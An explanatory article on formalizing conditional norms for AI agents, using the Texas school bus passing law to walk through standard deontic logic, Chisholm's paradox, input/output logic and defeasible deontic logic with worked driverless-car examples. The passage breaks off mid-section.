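# Formalizing Context-Dependent Rules for AI Agents

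## What is a rule that holds only in certain situations?

Many rules apply only in certain situations. Drivers must stop for a school bus while it picks up children with its red lights flashing, but may pass it at other times. A builder may enter a site once the city grants the permit. An airline clerk may refund certain tickets before departure but not after. Each of these rules is a conditional *norm*. A norm is any rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted.

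People handle such norms with little thought, but designers have to get the same behavior from AI agents (software that chooses and carries out actions with some independence, such as a driving system or a customer-service program built on a language model). One approach is to write the norm in an exact notation, so that a program given the relevant facts can work out what it must do now. Logicians were developing such notations by 1926, when Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of duty. In 1951 Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a full branch of symbolic logic.

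### The Texas school bus rule

Section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code*, a short law on passing a stopped school bus, has nearly all the important parts of a rule that holds only in certain situations. It applies to an "operator on a highway", which ordinarily means the driver of a car, and covers both oncoming drivers and those behind the bus.

The duty to stop starts when a school bus is standing on the highway to take on or let off a student and is operating its visual signal. These facts form the *activation condition*, which is what must be true for a norm to start binding, and both parts are necessary. In section 547.701, the Texas Legislature requires school buses to carry four alternately flashing red lights, two in front and two behind, visible at 500 feet in normal sunlight. The bus driver must switch on the warning lights when the bus "is being stopped or is stopped"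 for students, so the lights come on while the bus is still rolling. For those few seconds, an approaching driver sees the signal but has no duty yet under section 545.066. The duty also does not arise if a bus stops to pick up children but its lights are broken, because no signal is operating.

The norm's content has two parts. The operator "shall stop before reaching the school bus", which is a single act, and then "may not proceed until" the bus moves off, its driver signals the operator to go ahead, or the visual signal goes off. The second part requires continued waiting. These three events are the *termination conditions*, and any one of them makes the norm stop binding. The first and third undo the activation condition, but after the driver's signal the operator may go even though the bus is still standing and its lights are still flashing. An agent that checked only the activation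 condition would keep waiting after the driver had signaled it to go.

The legislature could have chosen a vaguer condition for ending the rule. Under section 545.202 of the same code, a driver who passes a streetcar on the right while passengers get off must wait until those passengers have "reached a place of safety", which someone has to judge. It is easier to see that a bus is moving, that its lamp is off or that its driver has waved. The bus driver mostly makes the harder judgment of whether the children are clear.

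Under the exceptions in subsection (b), an operator on a highway with separate roadways "is not required to stop" for a bus on a different roadway. An operator on a controlled-access highway also does not have to stop for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross. Unlike a termination condition, which ends a duty that has already begun, an exception prevents the duty from beginning. A driver on the far side of a median therefore does not have to stop under this section, even though the driver sees the same lights and children.

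Even this careful text leaves gaps that a programmer would have to fill. Read strictly, the words about the visual signal apply only to the duty to stop, not to the ban on proceeding, and the exceptions lift the duty to stop without mentioning the ban. Nobody reads the section that literally. Texas judges follow the *Code Construction Act*, a statute on how to read other statutes, which covers the Transportation Code because the legislature enacted that code under its statutory revision program. Under the act, judges presume that the legislature intended "a just and reasonable result". If an offense outside the Penal Code and the drug laws is still ambiguous, they read it in favor of the accused. A program applies such rules of interpretation only if someone writes them in.

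### Four atoms

A formal version of the rule needs *atoms*, the basic yes-or-no statements that it mentions. Four are enough for the core of the bus rule:

- *signal*: the bus is operating the visual signal that section 547.701 requires.
- *stopped*: the bus (not the car) is standing on the highway to take on or let off a student.
- *released*: since the duty began, the bus has moved off, or its driver has signalled the operator to proceed, or the visual signal has gone off.
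- *divided*: the highway has separate roadways and the bus is on a different one from the operator.

With these four atoms, the rule is that if *signal* and *stopped* are true and *divided* is false, the operator must stop before reaching the bus and must not proceed until *released* is true. The loading-zone exception would need a fifth atom, which would work the same way as *divided*.

| What is happening | *signal* | *stopped* | *released* | *divided* | Does the norm bind the driver? |
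|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus slows down with its lights flashing | true | false | false | false | Not yet |
| The bus stands with its lights flashing while children board | true | true | false | false | Yes |
| The bus driver waves the car on | true | true | true | false | No longer |
| Children board on the far side of a grass median | true | true | false | true | No |
| Children board on the far side of a left-turn lane | true | true | false | false | Yes |

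The second and last rows have identical values, so a formal rule must treat them alike. The only difficulty in the last row is deciding that a left-turn lane does not make *divided* true. Deciding from sensors, records or text whether an atom is true is called *grounding*. Seeing that a bus is standing still is not enough to ground *stopped*, because that atom also includes the purpose of the stop. But section 547.701 also forbids anyone to operate the warning lights except when the bus is stopping or has stopped for students, so the lights are good evidence of the purpose as well as a separate condition.

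### Obligation, prohibition and permission

In *The Analysis of Norms*, one of the Gifford Lectures, von Wright listed six components of a prescription: its character (whether it commands, forbids or permits), its content, its condition of application, the authority that issues it, its subjects and its occasion. He called the first three the "norm-kernel", and a formal rule has to capture these first. For the bus rule, the authority is the Texas Legislature and the subjects are operators.

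Texas drafters use fixed words to mark a rule's character. Under the Code Construction Act, unless the context requires another reading, "shall" imposes a duty, "may not" imposes a prohibition, "may" grants a permission or a power, and "is not required to" negates a duty. Section 545.066 uses "shall", "may not" and "is not required to" in these senses.

Logicians need only one of these notions as a starting point. In the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, obligation is basic and the rest follow by definition. With O(p) for "it is obligatory that p", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted":

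- F(p) means O(not p). To forbid proceeding is to oblige the driver not to proceed.
- P(p) means not O(not p). Proceeding is permitted when the driver has no duty to refrain from it.

The exception for separate roadways is written as "not O(stop)". A driver on the far roadway has no duty to stop, but this norm does not forbid stopping either. Likewise, when the bus driver waves a driver on, the ban on proceeding ends. The driver may then proceed as far as this norm is concerned, but has no duty to. If a child is still standing in front of the car, other norms govern what the driver may do.

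The scheme assumes that no one ever has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Large bodies of rules sometimes contain such conflicts.

Obligation resembles necessity in most of these definitions, but whatever is necessarily true is true, while something obligatory may fail to happen because people violate obligations. So a norm is *in force* when it binds the agent now, whether or not the agent obeys it. (Lawyers also call a statute in force once it has taken effect. Section 545.066 is in force in that sense even when there is no school bus on the road, but the narrower sense is the useful one for an agent.) A driver who speeds past the flashing lights violates the norm because it is binding at that moment, and can be fined $500 to $1,250. Von Wright made the same point about laws in general in the Gifford Lectures. The laws of the state prescribe, whereas the laws of nature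 describe, and only descriptions can be true or false, so disobeying a traffic law does not refute it.

Whether a rule can be enforced is a separate question from whether it applies. When Texas officials restrict trucks to one lane in a work zone, section 545.0653 bars enforcement until the signs are up. The restriction expires when the lane is no longer in a work zone, and the highway department must then take the signs down. Until a crew does so, the signs may still be visible to drivers and cameras even though the restriction has expired.

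### Regulative and constitutive rules

The duty to stop is a *regulative rule*, which makes conduct obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A *constitutive rule* determines what counts as what, and the philosopher John Searle gave its form as "X counts as Y in context C".

Subsection (f) of the bus law is constitutive. It defines a highway as having separate roadways only if they are separated by a space where vehicles may not drive, a physical barrier, or a clearly indicated dividing section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane alone does not count. Drivers cannot obey or disobey this definition, but a driver who misunderstands it may unknowingly break the regulative rule, because whether a highway is *divided* depends on both the definition and the road's physical layout.

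Whether the bus rule applies to AI systems is also a constitutive question. Under the general definition in Public.Law's *Texas Transportation Code*, an online copy of the statutes, an operator is a person who drives or has physical control of a vehicle, and a person is an individual, firm, partnership, association or corporation, which leaves out software. But under Section 545.454, when an automated driving system is engaged, meaning hardware and software that can perform the entire task of driving, the system itself "is the operator of the vehicle", including for judging whether the vehicle complied with traffic law. Section 545.066 therefore binds the driving system directly, though it doesn't mention automation. If a fully driverless car passes a bus illegally, however, the citation goes to the owner, or to the company that holds the state's authorization to run the vehicle, rather than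 to the driving system.

### Three kinds of change

It is easy to run together three ways in which an agent's duties can change.

The facts can change while a rule stays the same. At 7:42 the road is empty. At 7:43 a school bus is stopped at the corner with its lights flashing, and an approaching driver has a new duty under section 545.066. A *transition* is a change of situation at which one norm stops binding or another starts. A driver who has to wait for a school bus goes through at least two transitions.

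Lawmakers can also change the rule itself. Von Wright observed that when people disobey a law, the authority behind it first tries to correct their behavior and only sometimes alters the law. Texas lawmakers have tried both. In 2013 a bill by Fallon, *H.B. No. 1174*, raised the fine for a first offense of passing a school bus to its present range, from the previous $200 to $1,000. In 2025 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* rewrote the constitutive rule on driverless vehicles. Previously, the owner of an engaged driving system counted as the operator only for the purpose of assessing compliance; the bill struck out that text and made the system the operator instead. The state's Public Safety Commission can also exempt automated vehicles from a particular traffic law without any amendment to that law, if it finds no risk to public safety. An agent that deals with such changes needs to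 know which version of a rule applies on which day. Under the Code Construction Act, an increased fine does not by default apply to offenses committed before the increase.

The agent's role can also change. A woman driving a car with an automated system is the car's operator. When she engages the system, it becomes the operator and has the duty to stop for school buses until she switches it off. A school bus driver must operate the warning lights during the shift and stop for other school buses on the way home. A programmer could treat the role as another atom, but unlike the other atoms, it determines whom the norm binds.

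The discussion below mainly covers changes in the facts while the rule stays the same. These changes are by far the most frequent and leave the agent the least time to respond, often a few seconds.

### The agent's two tasks

An agent under a rule like this has to work out which norms are in force and then act on the answer. A driverless car that passes a school bus while children are boarding and the lights are flashing could have failed at either step. It may have worked out the norm incorrectly because the camera software missed the lights, setting *signal* to false, or because the system detected everything correctly but classified a left-turn lane as a divider. Or it may have correctly concluded that it had to stop, but its motion planner braked too late or gave more weight to keeping up with traffic. These failures look the same to a witness and lead to the same police citation, but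 their repairs have almost nothing in common.

Good behavior is no easier to interpret. A car that stops behind a school bus may have applied section 545.066, or it may have stopped because the car in front did. Texas requires a recording device in every driverless vehicle, but a record of speed and braking would not be enough to tell which explanation is right. An investigator would also need to know which atoms the system had marked as true when it chose to stop or drive on.

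## Why is "if the situation holds, the duty holds" not enough?

The best-known logic of obligation is standard deontic logic, a revised version of the system that von Wright proposed in 1951. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory is true in them. O(p) is true when p is true in all the ideal worlds, and P(p) is true when p is true in at least one. Logicians assume that there is at least one ideal world, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted (axiom D), and O(p) and O(not p) are never both true. Under another axiom, K, O(p → q) and O(p) together imply O(q). The arrow is the *material conditional* of ordinary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

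### The bus rule as a material conditional

Let *bus* be short for *signal* and *stopped* together, and let *stop* mean that the driver stops before reaching the bus. The obvious formula for the school bus rule is then

bus → O(stop)

When a bus is standing at the corner with its lights flashing, *bus* is true and O(stop) follows, as it should. But a material conditional is also true whenever its first part is false. On an empty road, "bus → O(stop)" is true, and so are "bus → O(accelerate)" and "bus → not O(stop)". All three would be true there even if Texas had no school bus law, so the formula cannot express what the legislature enacted. If a planning program used such conditionals at 7:42, before any bus appears, to work out what it would have to do if one did, every possible answer would count as true.

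The formula also keeps the duty in force when conditions are added. If *bus* is enough for the duty, then *bus* and *divided* together are enough, a step logicians call strengthening the antecedent. The exception for separate roadways is "divided → not O(stop)". When children board on the far side of a median, both formulas apply, so the driver both has and lacks a duty to stop. A programmer can avoid this by adding "not divided" to the condition. That works for one known exception, but someone has to foresee every exception when writing the rule, and the agent has to establish that each one is false before it can derive the duty.

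### Chisholm's four sentences

Better drafting does not solve a further problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. He set it out in four sentences about a man, usually called Jones. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them to expect him. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them to expect him. He does not go. The duty not to tell is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that arises because another duty was violated.

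The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formalization should keep both properties. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these options:

| Sentence | Closest formula | Other formula |
|---|---|---|
| Jones ought to go | O(g) | |
| If he goes, he ought to tell them | O(g → t) | g → O(t) |
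| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | not g → O(not t) | O(not g → not t) |
| He does not go | not g | |

The closest formulas lead to a contradiction:

1. O(g) and O(g → t) give O(t), by axiom K.
2. "Not g" and "not g → O(not t)" give O(not t), by ordinary logic.
3. O(t) and O(not t) cannot both be true, by axiom D.

Switching to the other formulas removes the contradiction but makes a sentence redundant. O(not g → not t) already follows from O(g), because Jones goes in every ideal world, so "not g" is false and the conditional is true in all of them. The same reasoning implies that it ought to be that, if Jones does not go, he burns his neighbors' house down. And g → O(t) follows from the fact that he does not go, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is false, just as any bus rule is true when the road is empty.

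Giving up axiom D does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that the two opposed duties can still be derived, and that in the remaining logic, a single such pair makes everything obligatory.

Chisholm's pattern arises as soon as designers tell an agent what to do after a mistake. Suppose a company gives its driverless cars the bus rule and two further instructions. A car that stopped must not file a violation report, and a car that drove past must file one. If a car drives past, standard deontic logic yields both a duty to file and a duty not to file. Even without that clash, it yields a combined duty to stop for the bus and report having failed to stop, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

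### Two kinds of detachment

*Detachment* is the step from a conditional norm and a true condition to a duty that binds now. Write O(q|p) for "if p, then q is obligatory", leaving open for the moment what makes it true. Logicians distinguish two patterns:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer O(q).
- Deontic detachment: from O(p) and O(q|p), infer O(q).

Jones ought to go, so by deontic detachment he ought to tell his neighbors. He does not go, so by factual detachment he ought not to tell them. Anyone who accepts both kinds of detachment without limits gets this conflict, however they analyze the conditional.

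The bus rule needs factual detachment, since an approaching driver who sees the flashing lights has to conclude what duty applies now. Deontic detachment gives the wrong answer. The bus driver ought to operate the signal while children board, and if the signal is operating, the approaching driver must stop. Chaining these two rules would require the approaching driver to stop even for a bus whose lights are broken, a duty that section 545.066 does not impose.

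Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, discuss a case with the same structure. John owes Peter $1,000, and if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. John's duty to pay does not by itself oblige Peter to write the receipt. They contrast this with an author whose page size requires 12-point type, which requires 10-point references. Deriving the second duty from the first is reasonable there because one person controls every step. They take from the logician David Makinson the principle that agents may assume they will meet their own duties but not that others will.

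Unrestricted factual detachment also goes wrong. In an example James Forrester published in 1984, a man who kills his mother ought at least to kill her gently. If he is in fact going to kill her, factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone. The equivalent norm for a driving system would be "if the car passes the bus, it must pass slowly". A planner that had already chosen to pass could derive the duty to pass slowly, obey it, and appear compliant.

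The usual remedy is to detach a duty only when its condition is *settled*, meaning it is too late to change. An approaching driver cannot change the fact that a bus is standing there with its lights on, so the duty to stop detaches. Whether the car passes is not settled until it is too late to brake. This gives sensible results, but the agent now has to know which conditions are settled as well as which are true.

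### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic, which took shape in the late 1960s, treats O(B|A) as a basic notion instead of building it from O and an arrow. Its users rank worlds from better to worse rather than sorting them into ideal and not ideal. O(B|A) is true when B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. For the driverless cars, with a bus standing at the corner, a suitable ranking from best to worst is:

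1. The car stops and files no report.
2. The car stops and files a report.
3. The car drives past and files a report.
4. The car drives past and files no report.

All three norms are true on this ranking. In the best worlds the car stops, the best worlds where it stops have no report, and the best worlds where it drives past have one. If a car does drive past, the actual world ranks lower than it could have, but no contradiction follows.

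A semantics that ranks worlds from best to worst does not support factual detachment, the step from a conditional duty and its condition to an unconditional duty. The unconditional O(stop) concerns the best worlds overall, which may contain no bus. So O(stop|bus), together with a real bus in the road, does not yield O(stop). Pigozzi and van der Torre write of Chisholm's case that the ranking represents the norms but "has little to say about" the fact. Defenders of this approach usually add a separate principle that allows detachment from settled conditions.

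The logic also handles exceptions awkwardly. A widely used version includes a principle from the theory of rational choice: if some of the best options in a large set also belong to a smaller set within it, they are the best options in the smaller set. Suppose O(stop|bus) is true and a median does not in itself make the world worse. Then some of the best worlds with a bus have a median, and drivers stop in all of the best worlds with a bus. By the principle, the ones with a median are also the best worlds with a bus and a median, so O(stop|bus and divided) is true, which rules out the exception for divided highways. To keep the exception, a programmer would have to rank every world with a school bus on a divided highway below the best world with one on an undivided highway, treating the median as if it were a violation. A ranking suits violations, which are worse than compliance, much better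 than it suits exceptions.

### Norms that turn facts into duties

Makinson and van der Torre (2000), in *Input/Output Logics*, took a different route. In their later overview, *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003), they start from the view, which von Wright also took of laws, that norms are neither true nor false. They therefore write a norm as a pair (a, x), with a condition a and a required result x, and never combine such pairs with "and", "or" or "not". Given a set of norms G and a set of facts A, the simplest version works in three steps:

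1. Work out everything that follows logically from A.
2. For each pair (a, x) in G whose condition a is among those consequences, collect x.
3. Work out everything that follows logically from the collected results. This is the output, the set of things that ought to be so.

In symbols, out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where Cn means "all logical consequences of". For the bus rule, G contains the pair (*signal* and *stopped* and not *divided*, *stop*). At 7:43 the facts satisfy the condition, so the output contains *stop*. At 7:42 no pair applies and the output contains only logical truths, which removes the problem with empty roads. Factual detachment is the central operation, and a designer can add deontic detachment by feeding results back in as conditions.

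Handling violations requires one more device. Suppose a car has the norms (*bus*, *stop*), (*stop*, *no report*) and (not *stop*, *report*), and that there is a bus but the car did not stop. The basic output contains both *stop* and *report*, which is the pragmatic oddity again. Makinson and van der Torre therefore keep only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here that means deleting (*bus*, *stop*), so the only remaining duty is *report*, which the car can still perform.

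But the deletion also removes the duty that the car violated, so the output no longer shows the violation. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. They add that if programmers use similar deletions to handle exceptions, violations and exceptions become hard to tell apart. For example, the output would show no duty to stop for either a car that illegally passes a bus or a car on the far side of a median, though only the first driver should be fined.

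The result also depends on how the programmer splits up the rule, a concern Makinson and van der Torre raise themselves. One programmer encodes the duties to stop and then wait as a single pair, (*bus*, *stop* and *wait*), and another as two pairs, (*bus*, *stop*) and (*bus*, *wait*). If a car brakes late and comes to rest beside the bus, the single pair is dropped entirely and the car may drive on past the children, but with two pairs it still has to wait. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting all such norms in advance, but say this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

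Strengthening the antecedent also holds in this logic. If the pair is just (*bus*, *stop*), adding *divided* to the facts cannot remove the duty. One solution distinguishes two kinds of permission. Something is negatively permitted if no norm forbids it, and positively permitted if the code expressly grants it. Only a positive permission can override a prohibition, because a negative one exists only where there is no prohibition. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) uses positive permissions to define duties with exceptions: something is obligatory if the norms yield it and no positive permission allows the contrary. Adding the permission (*divided*, not *stop*) then exempts a driver across the median from stopping, without any change to the bus rule.

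On this definition, however, an express permission always overrides any conflicting duty. If a police officer ordered the driver to stop, the permission would cancel both the officer's order and the bus rule. Olszewski and colleagues leave priorities among norms to later research.

### What a formalism for switching rules must do

Logicians already have checklists for Chisholm's problem. One by Carmo and Jones, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, includes consistency, independence of the sentences, the ability to derive actual duties and the ability to represent that a violation has occurred. Rules that switch on and off also need exceptions and overriding permissions. A programmer can test a formalism on the bus rule as follows:

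- Exceptions: start with *signal* and *stopped* true, so that the duty to stop is in force, then add *divided*. The duty must disappear without anyone rewriting the main rule, and it must not reappear when someone adds an irrelevant fact, such as rain.
- Violations without contradiction: let the car drive past on an undivided road. The formalism must yield the duty to file a report, no duty to withhold one, and a record that the car broke the duty to stop. Some defeasible logics have a compensation operator for such chains of duties.
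- Detachment of a current duty: with *signal* and *stopped* true and *divided* false, the result must be O(stop) with no condition attached, and on an empty road it must not be. This test takes the values of the atoms as given; norms that depend on what the agent believes need more.
- Permissions that override prohibitions: let the bus driver wave the car on while the lights are still flashing. The ban on proceeding must give way. If a police officer then orders the car to stay, the permission must give way in turn, which requires some statement of which norm wins, such as a superiority relation.

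## How does defeasible deontic logic decide which rule prevails?

Defeasible deontic logic is a formal system for norms that have exceptions. Its main element is the *defeasible rule*, whose conclusion holds unless an applicable contrary rule prevents it. A *superiority relation*, a stated ordering of the rules, determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. The philosopher Donald Nute developed the original defeasible logic, which did not cover obligations, in the 1980s and 1990s. Grigoris Antoniou, David Billington, Guido Governatori and Michael Maher worked out much of its theory, and Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, with others, extended it to obligations and permissions. Researchers have since used the extended logic to encode Queensland's overtaking rules and tried it on a robot arm.

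### Facts, rules and the ranking

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, divide a body of knowledge, which they call a theory, into five parts. For a school bus they could look like this:

- Facts are statements that the program treats as beyond dispute, such as "the bus is standing still".
- Strict rules (→) have no exceptions. The Texas definition of separate roadways contains one: if only a left-turn lane separates the two directions, then *divided* is false.
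- Defeasible rules (⇒) can lose to contrary evidence. If a bus is standing with its lights flashing, it has normally stopped for children.
- Defeaters (⇝) block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. If a mechanic is working on the lamps, the program should not conclude that the bus has stopped for children, but the mechanic's presence does not prove that it hasn't.
- The superiority relation (>) ranks rules. "r2 > r1" means that r2 prevails if both apply.

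The ranking matters only between rules with opposite conclusions, and it must not run in a circle.

Every conclusion has a tag. +Δq means that q follows from the facts and strict rules alone, and +∂q means that q is defeasibly provable. The tags −Δq and −∂q mean that the search for such a proof has demonstrably failed. +∂q holds if +Δq does, or if three conditions are met:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for q is applicable, meaning that all its own conditions are defeasibly provable.
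2. The opposite of q does not follow from the facts and strict rules.
3. Every rule for the opposite of q is either inapplicable, because at least one of its conditions demonstrably fails, or beaten, because a superior rule for q is applicable.

In symbols:

1. ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] such that ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a
2. −Δ∼q
3. ∀s ∈ R[∼q]: either ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a, or ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] such that ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a, and t > s

Here ∼q is the opposite of q, and A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r. R[∼q] contains all rules for ∼q, including defeaters, while R_sd[q] contains only the strict and defeasible rules for q.

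When one rule supports q, other rules that support q can also beat its attackers, which logicians call team defeat. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with a platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to call it a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons not to. Being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill. Neither reason outranks both attackers, but together they beat them, so the platypus is a mammal.

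If two opposing rules apply and neither outranks the other, the logic yields neither conclusion. Even a simple circular definition can also prevent it from reaching a conclusion. Given only the rule "if p, then p", it can neither prove p nor show that p is unprovable, so it can never dismiss an opposing rule that depends on p as inapplicable.

### The bus rule by hand

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adapts this condition to norms. An obligation to do something conflicts with an obligation not to do it and with a permission not to do it, but two opposite permissions do not conflict. If a permission conflicts with an obligation, only a stronger obligation rule can defeat the permission.

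Suppose that a bus has stopped for children, so that *stopped* is true throughout and the rules can leave it out. The bus rule and its exception are then:

- r1: *signal* ⇒ O(*stop*)
- r2: *signal*, *divided* ⇒ P(not *stop*)
- r2 > r1

On an undivided road, *signal* is the only fact. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Rule r1 supports O(*stop*), and its condition is a fact, so it applies.
2. The only attacker is r2. It needs *divided*, which is not among the facts, so it does not apply.
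3. No attacker is left, so O(*stop*) holds.

A material conditional would have required proof that the road was undivided. Here, the exception has no effect until there is a reason to apply it. The drawback is that a missing fact is treated as false, so a car whose map omits the median gets the same result as a car that has checked and found no median. With this exception, the mistake leads only to an unnecessary stop.

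On a divided highway, both *signal* and *divided* are facts:

1. Rule r1 still applies and supports O(*stop*).
2. Rule r2 now applies too. It is a permission, so only a stronger obligation rule could beat it, and r1 is not stronger. O(*stop*) therefore fails.
3. Rule r2 also supports P(not *stop*). Its only attacker is r1, which r2 outranks, so the permission holds.

If it is also raining, nothing changes, because no rule mentions rain. It is worth checking what happens if the programmer forgets the ranking or gets it backwards:

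| Facts | Ranking | Duty to stop? | Explicit permission not to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *signal* | r2 > r1 | Yes | No |
| *signal*, *divided* | r2 > r1 | No | Yes |
| *signal*, *divided* | none | No | No |
| *signal*, *divided* | r1 > r2 | Yes | No |

In the third row, the duty no longer binds because an unranked permission is enough to block it, even though nobody has decided that the exception should win. If a programmer writes a careless permission and forgets to rank it, the duty therefore stops binding without an error message.

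The ranking also handles the case where a police officer overrules a bus driver, which was a problem for definitions where an express permission always wins. Let w1 forbid proceeding while the signal is on, let w2 permit proceeding when the bus driver waves, and let w3 forbid proceeding when an officer orders the car to stay, with w2 > w1 and w3 > w2. When the driver waves, w2 beats w1 and the car may go. If an officer then orders it to stay, w3 beats w2 and the car may not go. The programmer doesn't need to rank w3 against w1, because both forbid proceeding.

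Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never yields both O(p) and O(not p), as long as the ranking has no cycles and the facts do not already contain opposed duties or permissions. This rules out the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox.

### Weak and strong permission

Weak and strong permission in defeasible deontic logic correspond to negative and positive permission in input/output logic. An action p is *weakly permitted* when O(not p) is refuted, and *strongly permitted* when a permissive rule for p applies and survives all attacks. Strong permission implies weak permission, but not the reverse. For example, a driver on an empty road has only weak permission not to stop, while a driver across the median from a school bus has strong permission.

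Weak permission can also come from an unresolved conflict. In one of Governatori and colleagues' examples, vehicles must not enter a park, but emergency vehicles must enter in an emergency, and nobody has ranked the two rules. When an ambulance arrives in an emergency, the program derives neither duty, so both entering and staying outside are weakly permitted. The crew could therefore wait at the gate without violating any derived duty.

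The effect of an exception depends on the type of rule a programmer uses to write it. Suppose drivers must not make U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. If the programmer encodes the sign as a stronger obligation rule, every driver who sees it has a duty to make a U-turn. A defeater or a permissive rule lifts the ban without creating that duty.

Weak and strong permissions have different consequences when another norm depends on them. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, discuss the Sea-Watch 3, a rescue ship that entered the port of Lampedusa in 2019 against an Italian government ban. They suppose that the captain had a duty to rescue migrants under one rule and a duty not to under another, with no ranking between the rules. They add an invented rule under which an official who forces a crew to carry out a rescue, when refraining is permitted,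 commits an offence. Because neither duty can be derived, refraining is weakly permitted, and the official is guilty as a result of the unresolved conflict. Governatori and Rotolo argue that a weak permission should not follow when someone's punishment depends on it, and that such a norm should require a strong permission or a stricter standard of proof.

### Fallback duties

For contrary-to-duty obligations, Governatori and colleagues use a compensation operator, ⊗, to write a chain of fallback duties. A company that runs driverless cars might adopt this rule:

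*signal* ⇒ O(*stop* ⊗ *report* ⊗ *withdraw*)

The car must stop. If it does not, it must report the violation, and if it fails to report, it must withdraw from service. Suppose that *signal* and "not *stop*" are facts. The logic derives O(*stop*) and, because the car did not stop, moves one step along the chain to derive O(*report*). O(*stop*) remains among the conclusions next to the fact that violates it, which preserves the record of the violation that was lost in the input/output logic described earlier.

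The 2012 system treats the duty to stop as violated, and moves to the next duty in the chain, if "not *stop*" is a fact or if *stop* is missing from the facts. A car that has just seen the flashing lights from 100 meters away has not stopped yet, so it would already have a duty to report itself. Governatori and Rotolo's 2023 version requires proof that the car did not stop. That works if the program adds "not *stop*" to the facts only once the car has passed the bus.

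A chain also affects who counts as compliant. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. Under a single chain, a customer who pays late with 10% interest has complied, though to a lower degree, whereas under three separate rules the same customer has violated two of them. By the same reasoning, a car that passes a school bus and files a report would comply with the company's chain, but Texas law does not treat a report as making up for the violation. A designer who agrees with Texas law should require the report in a separate rule that applies when the car had a duty to stop and failed to do so.

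Some statutes already have the form of a chain with an exception. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act bans unlicensed credit activity and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 units. Governatori and colleagues encode the ban and the penalty as one chain, with a stronger permissive rule for license holders.

### Where the priorities come from

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for conflicts between rules:

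- The more specific rule prevails over the more general one (*lex specialis*).
- The later rule prevails over the earlier one (*lex posterior*).
- The rule from the higher authority prevails over the rule from the lower one (*lex superior*).

The bus exception prevails under the first maxim because every case that meets the conditions of r2 also meets those of r1. In the Sea-Watch 3 case, a judge applied the third maxim and released the ship's captain on the ground that the international law of the sea prevails over a government decree.

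Whoever encodes the norms must write each entry in the superiority relation, since defeasible logic does not apply any of these maxims by itself. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, describes the relation as "explicit, programmable", in contrast to older systems that favored the more specific rule automatically. Governatori and colleagues define it as a set of pairs of rules, which does not record why one rule outranks another.

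A programmer could automate part of the work by storing the date and source of every rule, but the maxims can conflict, as when an old, specific rule contradicts a new, general one. Under the Texas Code Construction Act, the specific provision prevails as an exception unless the general one was enacted later and the legislature's "manifest intent" is that the general one prevail. A program can compare the dates, but someone has to read the statutes to find the manifest intent.

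People can also dispute the ranking itself. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) examines how to change a theory's conclusions by altering only the superiority relation. Lawyers are in a similar position when they can't change the facts or the statute but can argue that one provision outranks another.

### How fast it runs

Maher proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a defeasible theory in time proportional to the size of the theory. Reasoning in most comparable logics is much slower in the worst case. For example, cautious reasoning in default logic, a well-known alternative, is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known fast algorithm, even when the rules are simple.

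The algorithm first rewrites the theory without defeaters or rankings, which makes it larger by at most a constant factor. Then, whenever it proves a condition, it deletes that condition from every rule, and whenever it refutes one, it deletes the rules that need it. A rule with no conditions left supports its conclusion. Each condition and each rule can be deleted only once, so the total work is proportional to the size of the theory. Governatori and colleagues report the same linear complexity for the version with obligations and permissions. Antoniou and colleagues mention a program, Deimos, that can handle hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules.

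The result assumes that the theory is finite and propositional, meaning that its rules contain no variables. A rule about any car and any bus must therefore become a separate rule for each pair, so 200 cars and 50 buses turn one rule into 10,000, and the running time is linear in the size of this expanded list. Maher notes that the full version with variables is only recursively enumerable, so a program can list everything that follows but may never establish that something does not. The result also does not cover the work of finding out whether a bus's lights are flashing.

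### When two cameras disagree

A car has two cameras pointed at a school bus. Camera A detects flashing lights and camera B detects none, and the designers have no reason to trust one more than the other. The car also has a weak default duty to keep traffic moving. The rules are:

- c1: *A detects flashing* ⇒ *signal*
- c2: *B detects no flashing* ⇒ not *signal*
- r1: *signal* ⇒ O(*stop*)
- m: ⇒ O(not *stop*)
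- r1 > m

Rule m has no conditions, so it always applies. The statement *signal* is *ambiguous* because one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its opposite, and the ranking does not decide between them. Logicians handle this ambiguity in two ways.

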